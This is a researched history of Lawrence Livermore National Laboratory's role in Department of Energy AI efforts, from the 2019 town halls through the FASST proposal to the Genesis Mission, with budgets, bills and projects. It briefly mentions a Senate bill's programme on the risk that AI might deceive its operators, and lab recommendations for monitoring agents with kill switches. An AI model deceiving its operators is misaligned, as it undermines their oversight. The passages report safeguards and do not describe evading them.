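# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the Department of Energy's AI programmes, from the 2019 town halls to FASST and the Genesis Mission

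## Livermore and the Department of Energy's first AI plans, 2019 to 2021

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Livermore, or LLNL) is a US government research laboratory in California, east of San Francisco. Its main work is designing nuclear weapons and judging whether those in the US stockpile would still work. Its scientists have relied heavily on computer simulation for this since the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. These simulations produce a great deal of data, which is one reason the laboratory began to take machine learning seriously.

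The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), which has tried three times to build a national AI programme from its laboratories' work. The first attempt, in 2019, consisted of a series of town hall meetings and a new coordinating office. In 2024 the department proposed a programme called FASST, and in November 2025 a presidential executive order created the Genesis Mission, which replaced FASST. Livermore had some part in all three attempts, but other laboratories or the department's headquarters often led, and Livermore's part in 2019 was small.

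### The laboratories and their sponsors

DOE owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run nearly all of them. Livermore's contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, employs the staff and manages the site, while the government owns the buildings and pays for most of the research. The official term for a laboratory run this way is a federally funded research and development centre.

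Each laboratory has a main sponsor within the department, which largely decides what the laboratory works on. Livermore's sponsor is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, which also sponsors Los Alamos and Sandia. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley answer to the Office of Science, which funds basic research. Their work is mostly open, and they run large instruments that outside scientists can apply to use, such as Argonne's X-ray source and Oak Ridge's neutron source. Livermore does open science too, but its priority is weapons work, much of which is secret. NNSA and the Office of Science have separate budgets and chiefs, so an AI plan from one does not automatically cover the other's laboratories.

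Livermore began organising its own AI work before the department drew up its first AI plans. In 2018 it set up a Data Science Institute to connect the data scientists spread across its programmes. The institute was in-house and had no role elsewhere in the department.

### What "AI for science" means in practice

"AI for science" covers any use of machine learning to build models from data, alone or with simulation, to make or speed up scientific findings. Livermore's best-known example is a 2022 forecast about nuclear fusion, which came slightly after the period covered here but shows the method more clearly than the planning documents do.

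The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires the world's most energetic laser at a target a few millimetres across. The target holds a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the capsule collapses fast and evenly enough, the fuel fuses, and the heat this releases drives further fusion at an accelerating rate. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 1.5. The forecasters used "ignition" to mean a gain above 1, which no laboratory had reached before this shot.

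To make the forecast, the team first ran a large set of simulations and trained a neural network to reproduce the results. A detailed simulation of one shot takes so much computing time that the team could not run one for every combination of conditions that might arise. The trained network, called a surrogate, gives roughly the simulation's answer in a small fraction of the time. *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* (2019) describes an early surrogate for this kind of fusion. The surrogate's output included simulated X-ray images of the target from several angles and single numbers of the kind that instruments record during a shot.

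A surrogate alone inherits the simulation's errors. Real capsules have flaws, the laser never fires exactly the same way twice, and the physics in the code is approximate. So the team used earlier shots to estimate how far real experiments depart from the ideal, and how much that departure varies from shot to shot. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues call the result "data-informed uncertainty" in their slides for a workshop in Vienna, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023).

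The last step turns that uncertainty into a probability. In outline, one draws many plausible sets of conditions for the coming shot, weighted by what the past shots make likely, and asks the fast model for the gain in each case. Then

probability of ignition ≈ (draws with a gain above 1) ÷ (all draws).

*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports that the probability of ignition was put at more than 70% before the shot. But Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, written from the team's side, gives a figure of around 50% a week before the experiment. The outcome is only weak evidence about which number was better, because a single success favours a 70% forecast over a 50% one by just 1.4 to 1. It seems more impressive that the team committed to a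 forecast beforehand, and that the model gave this design a much better chance than any earlier one.

### The town halls of 2019

Between July and October 2019, the Department of Energy's Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories held four town hall meetings on AI for science, one at each laboratory and the last in Washington. Rick Stevens of Argonne, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley chaired them. More than 1,000 scientists and engineers from laboratories, universities and companies attended.

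The 2019 town halls copied the format of those the same three laboratories had held in 2007 on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. By 2019 DOE was building three of these machines, including one for Livermore, so the organisers had a precedent for town halls leading to a very large programme.

At the laboratory meetings, participants spent the first day on fields of science and the second on techniques the fields share, such as software, data and the mathematics of learning. Sixteen expert teams then each wrote a chapter of the Department of Energy's *AI for Science*, published in 2020. Each team had to describe the state of its field, set out the hard problems and sketch a ten-year plan. The subjects ranged from chemistry, biology and fusion to computer hardware and "AI at the edge", which means running models beside an instrument instead of in a distant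 data centre.

The chemists thought machine learning could cut the time needed to find a new class of battery material from 14 years to less than five. Others pointed out that the department could not expect to buy all its AI hardware off the shelf, because some of its microscopes and light sources need a response within about 100 nanoseconds, whereas self-driving cars need one within milliseconds. The team on facilities hoped to connect the department's instruments and computers within ten years, so that an experiment could automatically use whichever machine was free.

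A few demands recur across the fields:

- Models should take in known physics, since most machine learning of the time ignored everything except the raw data.
- Scientists needed software that could join AI models to large simulations, because each project was building its own.
- Laboratories should label and store their data so that other people, and other people's models, could use it.
- Researchers needed ways to tell when a model could be trusted: how confident it was, whether it had learned an accidental pattern, and how it behaved outside its training data.

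That last demand was about scientific instruments, such as whether a surrogate gives the right answer or whether a controller could safely run an accelerator. It had little to do with general-purpose chatbots, although later arguments for AI safety testing at the laboratories overlap with it.

The document is loose as a plan for government, and it states that it is not a detailed implementation plan. It proposes working with industry on a common set of AI tools for designing and running DOE's instruments, and on continued investment in the largest computers and the data systems and software to go with them. It also argues that US leadership would depend on progress in applications, software, theory and hardware together.

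The appendices to the Department of Energy report list 85 people who made significant contributions to the text. Of these, 79 worked at Argonne, Oak Ridge or Berkeley. Livermore had one contributor, Ana Kupresanin, who is also listed among the chapter leads at the front of the report. Los Alamos also had one, and Sandia had none.

Livermore was more visible at the meetings themselves. About 20 of its staff registered, including Brian Spears, later the first author of the ignition paper. Five helped to lead breakout sessions, on imaging, statistics and uncertainty, advanced manufacturing, science-informed learning, and the use of AI with simulation. Livermore had plenty to offer on these subjects, and a session leader can influence a chapter without getting a writing credit. Still, Livermore neither convened nor chaired the meetings, and it supplied only about one in fifty of the people who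 came and roughly one in eighty of the writers. Even the overview chapter's fusion examples come from tokamaks, which confine fuel with magnets, rather than from Livermore's laser. The town halls seem to have been an Office of Science exercise in which the weapons laboratories were guests.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office

On 6 September 2019, while the town halls were still going on, Secretary of Energy Rick Perry separately announced an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO). The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) describes it as the "coordinating hub" for AI work across DOE, and as part of the President's call for a national AI strategy. The office would bring existing efforts together, arrange partnerships, and help American researchers get access to federal data, models and supercomputers.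 The announcement mentions no budget or power to direct the laboratories.

A week later the Department of Energy collected reactions in *What They Are Saying* (2019). Bill Goldstein, Livermore's director, wrote that his laboratory and others had found AI useful for the nuclear security mission, and that he looked forward to working with the new office. Little can be inferred from his support, since twelve other laboratory directors sent similar statements and a director would be expected to welcome a new office of the department that owns his laboratory. The only detail specific to Livermore is that Goldstein began with nuclear weapons work, while most of the others began with energy or basic science.

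On the same page, Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, looked forward to a summit in Chicago on AI for industry, which took place that October. The summit, one of a DOE series called InnovationXLab, brought companies and laboratory scientists together to look for problems that AI might solve. Kearns described Argonne as the host and expected hundreds of business and scientific leaders to attend. No other director, including Goldstein, mentioned the summit, so these statements contain no evidence that Livermore helped to plan it.

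In October 2019 Perry told the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine how DOE should use AI. The board's August 2020 report, *SEAB Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Working Group*, describes AITO's first months. By early 2020 AITO had built the AI Exchange, a database with summaries of more than 300 department-funded AI projects. It was also chairing an AI committee with members from across the department, preparing training for staff, and working on a DOE-wide AI strategy.

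The database was supposed to show who was working on what, so that projects would stop duplicating each other. But AITO had sent its initial request for information to the department's programme offices and left out work at the 17 laboratories, where most of the research happens.

The office's powers were also unsettled. Its plan of action included an item to "secure authorities, direction and resources". In April 2020, seven months after the launch, its director, Cheryl Ingstad, told the advisers that a document setting out those authorities was still going through approval and asked for their guidance on what the authorities should be.

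### The advisory board's verdict

The advisers' working group interviewed DOE's leaders and visited four laboratories. It praised the AI research it saw, including work at laboratories that support NNSA, but concluded that the department had no coordinated AI strategy and no "institutional home able to operationalize the strategy". Almost a year earlier, Perry had created an office that was meant to serve a very similar purpose.

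The complaints behind the verdict were practical. Researchers told the group that they had to become AI experts to do their chemistry or physics, and that each project started from scratch because nobody had a way to pass on data, models or lessons. The group thought security for AI systems was getting too little attention. It also saw no career path for people who wanted to specialise in AI, and expected the laboratories to lose them.

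As a remedy, it proposed a new body, the DOE-wide AI Capability, with lasting leadership and long-term funding. In the preliminary version of March 2020, the body would have a central hub with shared data, computing and expert staff, plus an office at every laboratory. The group insisted that it cover the defence laboratories as well as the science ones.

Ingstad replied that the proposed duties could be written into AITO's own mission. She agreed with the idea of a hub with branches but warned against too much centralisation, because AI specialists do their best work beside the people who know the problem, and a central institute might pull them away. The advisers argued that the department wastes money if every laboratory solves the same problem separately. Both points seem partly right, and the balance probably depends on the laboratory. A shared data store would be harder to arrange at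 Livermore, where much of the most valuable data is classified, than at Argonne. The advisers knew this and wanted the new body to lead the review of data for secrets. Their final recommendations kept the new capability but did not name AITO as the place for it.

In an appendix to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board report, the department's programmes list their AI projects. NNSA's simulation programme was starting a machine-learning portfolio in the 2020 budget year to make weapons design and stockpile assessment more efficient. Livermore had seven lines of work in it, the same number as Sandia and two fewer than Los Alamos. Livermore's work included surrogate models to replace calculations that take a lot of computing time, machine learning inside the physics codes, tests of new AI hardware with its makers, and methods for measuring the uncertainty in a neural network's answers.

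The ignition forecast, one of the best demonstrations of AI for science, also relied mainly on surrogate models and estimates of uncertainty. Livermore was developing these methods, with support from the weapons budget, in the same months that it contributed one of the 85 writers of the department's public vision of AI for science. That work does not appear to have needed the town halls or AITO.

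AITO's original vision was to make DOE a world-leading AI enterprise. By December 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, it wanted DOE to be the government's lead agency for all civilian use of AI. The documents from these years show an inventory, a committee and a strategy in preparation, but no research programme of the office's own and no settled authority over other research programmes. They end too early to show what became of the office.

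Livermore again acted on its own in December 2021, when it launched the AI Innovation Incubator (AI3) to set the laboratory's AI strategy and work with companies. AI3 was more outward-looking than the Data Science Institute, which mainly served people inside the laboratory. It could also represent Livermore's AI work when the department's laboratories resumed joint planning at a new round of workshops in the summer of 2022.

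## The FASST proposal and Livermore's part in it, 2022 to 2024

In the summer of 2022 the department's laboratories held a second round of AI workshops, guided jointly by the Office of Science and NNSA, and this time Livermore was one of the organisers. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*, the three laboratories that had run the 2019 town halls led the series with the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Many ideas from the workshops reappeared in FASST, which Congress never wrote into law.

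### The 2022 workshops and their report

Livermore and Berkeley organised the workshop that met at the University of California, Davis, from 26 to 28 July 2022. The event notice, Partnership on AI's *Advanced Research Directions in AI for Science and Security* (2022), lists two main subjects: how AI could work out the properties of materials and molecules and design new ones, and how large models could absorb and combine scientific knowledge. Participants also discussed the data, chips, software and mathematics that both would need. They had to recommend investments as well as research topics, so the workshop partly served to make a case for funding.

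Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, combined the results of the whole series. The 2019 writers had gone field by field. Carter and colleagues started from six AI capabilities that many fields could share:

1. Surrogate models, the fast stand-ins for simulations that Livermore used in its ignition forecast.
2. Foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known kind.
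3. Property inference and inverse design, where a scientist specifies the properties wanted and the model works back to a material or structure that might have them.
4. Design, prediction and control of complicated engineered systems, such as reactors and particle accelerators.
5. Autonomous discovery, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out.
6. Programming and software engineering, including the adaptation of old scientific codes to new computers.

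Carter and colleagues thought that DOE would end up following others if each research group kept trying AI on its own problem, an approach that had seemed reasonable in 2019. They reasoned that one very large model could serve many groups, but no single group could build it. They asked for campaigns on the scale of the department's exascale computing project, each with hundreds of people preparing data, training a model and testing it.

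Their report also has a chapter on NNSA, which wanted AI to speed up every stage of a weapon's life, from finding new materials through design and manufacturing to checking weapons in service. The most ambitious goal was to shorten the time needed to produce the first unit of a weapon, which is more than ten years. A more modest use was tracing the cause of a fault in a component. After inspectors find a fault, staff can spend months searching old design, manufacturing and test documents, and a foundation model trained on such documents might do much of the searching. The chapter also covers the detection of nuclear proliferation. Much of the chapter's content came from earlier planning by NNSA's simulation programme, so the workshops probably did more to bring the weapons agenda into a department-wide plan than to create it.

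Livermore's Rob Neely sat on the six-person programme committee, which had one member from each leading laboratory. Seven of the 39 key contributors also came from Livermore: Timo Bremer, Michael Goldman, Ana Kupresanin, Luc Peterson, Brian Spears, Dave Stevens and Brian Van Essen. Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge had seven each too. Kupresanin had been Livermore's only contributor in 2019. The list doesn't show who wrote which passage, but Livermore had clearly moved from a minor role in the planning to a central one.

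### How FASST was supposed to work

FASST stands for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) gives its aim as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The plan had four pillars, each dependent on the one before it. The most detailed version of the plan is a set of slides by Rick Stevens of Argonne, who had co-chaired the 2019 town halls.

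The first pillar was AI-ready data. Laboratories would collect, clean and label the output of their instruments and simulations so that models could learn from it. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens set a target of 1,000 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which developers split training data) over five years. By his figures, GPT-4 and Llama 3, then leading models from OpenAI and Meta, had each learned from about 15 trillion. The comparison probably makes the plan look more impressive than it is, since a model may not learn as much from a token of sensor readings as from a token of text. Stevens also warned that delays in the data would hold up everything else.

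The second pillar was computing. The prepared data would go to new supercomputers built for AI. Stevens wanted these kept separate from the department's existing machines, because training a dozen large models a year on those machines would crowd out the scientists who use them for simulation. He planned a few large sites for training and about ten for running the finished models.

The laboratories would use these computers to train the third pillar, a set of trustworthy foundation models, each covering a discipline such as biology, materials or nuclear security. Some would be open to outside scientists, and others would serve national security. "Trustworthy" meant, among other things, that a model should obey the known laws of physics, give reproducible results and resist attempts to extract restricted information. Stevens listed these as goals, and how to assess a model's scientific knowledge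 as an open question. This seems to have been the least developed part of the plan.

Applications were the fourth pillar. Researchers would adapt each foundation model to particular jobs, eventually hundreds or thousands of them.

Brian Spears, who by then directed Livermore's AI3, gave the example of a material for fusion reactors that can withstand radiation. Combined with Stevens's slides, it shows how the pillars were supposed to connect:

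- **Data:** the laboratories assemble simulations and measurements of materials, along with records from fusion experiments and reactors. Stevens allotted 60 trillion tokens to materials and 100 trillion each to fusion and reactors.
- **Computing:** one of the new training machines uses this data to build a general model of materials and chemistry.
- **Model:** scientists check the model's predictions against experiments and known physics before relying on them.
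- **Application:** a fusion team adapts the model to radiation damage and asks it for promising candidates. The team then simulates the best ones and tests them in the laboratory.

Any gain would come from the last step. A good model would let the team spend its laboratory time on a short list of materials instead of a very large number. But the team would still have to make and irradiate samples, and AI does not necessarily make that much faster.

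Stevens also set yearly targets. The department already had roughly 20 AI exaflops of computing capacity, where one AI exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second at the lower precision that AI can tolerate.

| Budget year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
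| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

He estimated that the work would take 2,000 full-time staff. In AI or Not's *Brian Spears and Pamela Isom*, a 2024 podcast interview, Spears gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000 and also mentioned about a dozen models and hundreds to thousands of applications. The two men were evidently working from a common plan, though the overlap does not show which laboratory drafted it.

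### The arguments for it

Stevens and Spears both argued that the government had fallen behind industry. Stevens thought American companies led the world in commercial AI, but that the government invested too little in AI for purposes that were neither commercial nor military, and that officials had focused on AI's risks and neglected its uses. Spears said Meta had bought the equivalent of 600,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, for 2024 alone. Livermore's new exascale computer, the first for NNSA, had somewhat more than 30,000.

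Both also argued that DOE had scientific data that companies lacked. Stevens called the department the world's largest producer of scientific data, classified and unclassified, and Spears said it held the largest collection of physical science data on the planet. An AI company probably could not get hold of weapons data or decades of records from DOE's instruments, but it is less clear how much of this data was usable. Isom, the podcast's host, who had worked at the department, recalled a great deal of information there that nobody was using, and the advisory board had complained in 2020 that projects had no way to pass on their data. Nobody had shown, either, that a foundation model trained on all of it would beat smaller models built for each problem.

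Stevens made most of the argument about governing AI. He wrote that regulators would need deep expertise "independent from the industry to be regulated", and that DOE could supply it as a trusted neutral party. Spears made a similar point when he said that the department had to understand what AI could do, including the threats, and called FASST a "public conscience effort". But in the interview he did not propose that DOE advise regulators.

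The weak point here is independence, because FASST relied on partnerships with the companies that a regulator would have to judge. Spears said he had recently met a group of them to discuss how to build FASST. Laboratory scientists would still be more independent than a company's own staff, and they would understand the technology better than most officials. Their neutrality would depend on the terms of the partnerships, which had yet to be written.

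Spears put more weight on competition with China. He believed that whichever country got slightly ahead in AI would pull away and might stay ahead permanently. He offered no evidence for this in the interview, and Isom, who introduced him as a friend, did not press him. Under Stevens's timetable, the programme would deliver its first three models in the 2026 budget year, which might well be too late if a small lead soon becomes permanent.

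### Livermore at the AI Expo

The department announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) quotes the deputy energy secretary, David Turk, who asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Turk added that this was already happening in Livermore's fusion research. That was generous, since the ignition forecast relied on a network trained for one kind of experiment, not a general model of physics. But the remark shows that Livermore was useful to the department because it had a famous result to cite.

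The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024) lists a talk by Spears on the first day and a DOE panel on the second about why the department needed to build its own AI capabilities. The panel included three laboratory scientists (Spears, Ian Foster of Argonne and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos) and two officials, one from the Office of Science and one from NNSA. Other Livermore staff demonstrated a system for developing self-driving laboratories and a virtual-reality tool for 3D printing research.

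Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that its director, Kim Budil, also attended, along with Turk and the head of NNSA. Her presence indicates support for the department's plans, but Spears made Livermore's detailed arguments.

Later in 2024 Spears made the case for FASST to fusion researchers at an American Physical Society meeting. *Frontier AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST)*, the abstract he wrote and presented alone, focuses on digital twins, computer models that track a real machine or experiment. He pictured laboratories in which AI runs the physical experiment and its digital twin side by side, so that each informs the other. The abstract is good evidence that Spears had become a leading advocate for FASST, but not that Livermore created the programme, because he credits DOE with building it.

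### The Department of Energy AI Act

On 10 July 2024, six days before the department published its roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST in law. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would have required the Secretary of Energy to set up at least eight AI centres at national laboratories, chosen by competition, and to give each at least $30 million a year. The Secretary would also have had to hire at least 500 researchers. The bill included a programme to evaluate AI's safety and security risks, including the risks that AI might help with nuclear weapons or deceive its human operators.

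It did not reserve a centre for Livermore or any other named laboratory. It also would not have guaranteed the $2.4 billion, because an authorisation in Congress sets up a programme and suggests how much to spend, but the money has to come from a separate appropriation. Dabbs pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024) that the department could not carry out its plan unless Congress funded it.

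On 12 September the department asked the public how its laboratories could best provide a national AI capability. Replies were due by 11 November. In December it reopened the request until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time. The reopening notice, *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (Department of Energy, 2024), still describes FASST as a proposed initiative, seven months after FASST's launch.

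On 21 November the Senate energy committee replaced the bill's entire text and sent it to the full Senate. The new version kept FASST, the eight centres, the 500 researchers and the risk programme. It dropped the original $2.4 billion a year and the minimum payment to each centre, and set no other amount for FASST. Opponents do not seem to have forced the change, since a Senate substitute text for the *Department of Energy AI Act* carries the names of Manchin and Murkowski themselves.

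A separate House bill dated 18 September had a similar name. AGORA's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, puts its budget at $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate bill's original annual figure. Neither bill became law. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) gives the Senate bill's last action as placement on the calendar on 21 November, and shows no votes. The Senate bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

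### Cost, duplication and private computing

Divyansh Kaushik, a vice-president at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but he called the President's budget request of $455 million only a starting point. He thought that, judged against private investment, the programme would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer told Axios that the laboratories had discussed sums of that size in a briefing the year before.

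Even the Senate's original $12 billion was less than Kaushik's estimate. Spears put Meta's computing purchases for 2024 at $10 billion to $15 billion, roughly what the bill offered FASST over five years.

The laboratories had recently claimed an advantage in computing. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that two DOE supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora, would have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI used to train GPT-4 by the end of that year. A year later, FASST's advocates were stressing how far behind the government was. Both comparisons could be accurate, because the first was with the machine used to train one model and the second was with a company's whole stock of new chips. Still, the laboratories used first an advantage and then a shortage to support much the same request. The shortage seems to better describe what FASST would have faced, since companies were buying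 chips rapidly and DOE's machines also had to serve thousands of other scientists.

DOE said it did not intend to compete with industry. Helena Fu, who directed the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in, using models that work in the language of biology, chemistry or physics. Spears said that DOE would not replicate what industry already had, and that AI3 existed partly to bring companies and their tools to the laboratory.

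This is a good answer to the worry about duplicating chatbots, but it is less convincing on cost. Stevens's plan called for up to a dozen large models a year and for 50 times the department's existing AI computing by 2030, and scientific models need the same scarce chips and electricity as commercial ones. Adapting models that companies had already built would have been cheaper. Stevens was willing to start that way, with open models that the laboratories would replace as better ones arrived, but he still wanted DOE to train its own.

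Manchin answered the question of duplication differently. He said in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that using the existing laboratories would protect taxpayers' money and be quicker than starting from scratch. That is a sound reason to prefer DOE over a new agency, but it does not show how much DOE should build for itself.

Kaushik also warned that if DOE alone held the models trained on classified data, an adversary who broke into one could extract secrets from a single place. He thought advanced cybersecurity would be critical, and the revised Senate bill added data theft to the risks that the department had to study. The bill understates the difficulty, though, because much of the plan's value came from combining data that the laboratories had previously kept apart.

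### How FASST lapsed

FASST seems to have ended without a formal announcement. The Senate bill expired in early January 2025 without becoming law, and the administration that had proposed the programme left office later that month. The public could still send comments until 17 February, and Department of Energy (2025) slides circulating that month at Brookhaven, another of its laboratories, still included an overview of FASST.

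In November 2025 the Genesis Mission took its place. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD* lists Spears as the new programme's technical director.

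## The Genesis Mission and Livermore's work under it, 2025 and 2026

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy in charge of it. Unlike FASST, Genesis did not have to wait for Congress to pass a bill, but an executive order cannot provide funding, and a year later the mission was still short of money.

### What the order created

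The order, which the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) prints in full, centres on a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is supposed to bring together:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- scientific data from the government, companies and open sources, plus data from simulations
- foundation models for particular sciences, and AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps
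- robotic laboratories and factories in which AI can direct the work.

A diagram in LLNL's slide set *Genesis Mission* (2026) shows how these parts should connect. A scientist types in a question. One agent finds the relevant data and another proposes a hypothesis. Other agents then set up simulations on a supercomputer, design an experiment for a robotic laboratory and analyse the results.

The order also gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department published 26 challenges, on subjects such as fusion, critical minerals, the electricity grid and particle accelerators. By November 2026 there were 33, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), and 20 federal agencies were taking part.

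Some of the challenges may be older than the mission. One of the LLNL slides traces the 26 challenges back to 134 proposals that DOE's offices submitted in late 2024, when FASST was still active. An AI agent seems to have compiled the slide from old files, so it is weak evidence, though its account is plausible.

The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, found the goal in the Department of Energy's press release; it is not in the order. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the budget request for the office that would run the mission, repeats the goal without defining productivity or giving a starting figure. Without that definition and figure, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether the mission met its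 goal.

### How it compares with FASST

All four of FASST's pillars reappear in some form in the Genesis Mission. The data pillar has grown, because the order covers other agencies' data as well as DOE's. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take a huge amount of effort. Stevens had warned about the same obstacle in 2024.

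The department again wants new AI supercomputers, and it brought the first, Lux at Oak Ridge, into service within the mission's first year. Companies now also contribute computing time.

The biggest change is probably in the models. Under FASST the laboratories were to train their own. The order still calls for scientific foundation models, but the mission's models team plans to combine leading commercial models with DOE's expertise, and it puts much more emphasis on agents. Using commercial models should cost less, though it makes the department more dependent on the companies that supply them. Applications, the last pillar, have become the list of challenges, for which teams compete.

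The order founding the mission omits most of FASST's aims on trustworthy models and AI governance. It requires cybersecurity, protection of classified data and strict vetting of users, but does not address whether models obey known physics or give reproducible results. It also includes nothing similar to the Senate bill's programme to study AI's risks or Stevens's idea that DOE should give regulators independent expertise.

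Some of the technical work continues at a lower level. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts*, which adds up AI spending across the department's offices, includes research on how to "benchmark, verify, and validate" new AI capabilities and refers to governance frameworks in the department's AI strategy. The most concrete proposals are recommendations from a working meeting on agents, which appear in the LLNL slides. Under these proposals, an agent could search the literature with light supervision, but one that controls physical equipment would need a fixed procedure, minimal access rights, independent monitoring and a kill switch. Teams would give agents more freedom only as evidence of reliability built up, and would keep a record of every serious run. These rules are sensible, but they are only recommendations, and they cover scientific agents inside the laboratories rather than AI's wider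 risks.

### Where the money comes from

Congress had approved some money for similar purposes before the order. A 2025 tax and spending law included $115 million for AI in nuclear security missions, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, as well as funds for cloud computing and scientific AI models. FedScoop reported that the department announced $320 million in investments in December 2025 and later opened a competition worth at least $293 million. Congress gave the mission's own office nothing for the 2026 budget year, so these sums presumably came from the 2025 law and the budgets of existing offices.

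For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for that office, the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, all of it new to the office. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows the total for the offices under Gil rising by only $116 million, so cuts elsewhere in that group would have covered nearly $1.1 billion of the request. The Office of Science alone would have lost 13% of its budget.

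AI work outside the new office would have shrunk as well. According to Department of Energy figures, the department's AI spending is $889 million in 2026 and $1.97 billion in the 2027 request, of which $769 million is outside the new office. NNSA's part would have fallen from $283 million to $225 million, which matters to Livermore as an NNSA laboratory.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. Wilkinson reported that, by 23 November 2026, a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices and Congress had not passed a 2027 budget. DOE is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

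Companies have committed $2.5 billion worth of computing, access to models and similar help. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, though some of that may be money they already had. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission's impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Whether or not that happened in 2026, the 2027 request would have moved research funds toward Genesis.

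### Livermore's part

Livermore's Brian Spears is the mission's technical director. Gil, as director, sets its priorities and argues for its budget in Congress. Five teams do the technical work, covering infrastructure, data, models, the national challenges and partnerships. The slides describing these teams carry a Livermore document number, so the laboratory evidently helps explain the mission's design as well as carry it out. But the mission is department-wide, and other laboratories run large parts of it.

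In July 2026 the department announced 278 Genesis projects, nearly all of them in a first phase meant to find out which ideas are promising. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, reported that Livermore would lead 10 and join 19 led by others, which gives it a part in about one project in ten. Berkeley Lab leads 13 (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Among the other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos leads seven (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects*, 2026) and Sandia leads six (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*).

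The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes the 278 projects announced in July as selected for award negotiations, so their funding was not yet final. First-phase projects that pass a review can win a larger award for another three years, and the rest end. In October the Department of Energy announced 12 of the larger awards, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

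Livermore's ten projects range from proteins that bind metals to the modelling of clouds. Two of them give an idea of the work:

- Fusion targets. Small flaws in a target can spoil a fusion shot, and high-precision targets are hard to make. Livermore will collect data from 3D printing and use AI to improve the process.
- The expansion of the universe. The Rubin Observatory in Chile is surveying the sky on a scale that makes the usual statistical calculations very slow. Livermore wants AI to estimate cosmological quantities faster, with an error range for each.

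The published summaries are one line each and give no measure of success. For the targets, one could count how many meet the specification and measure how long each takes to make. For the observatory, the AI's results should match those of the slower calculations, and the true value should fall inside the AI's error range about as often as the AI predicts.

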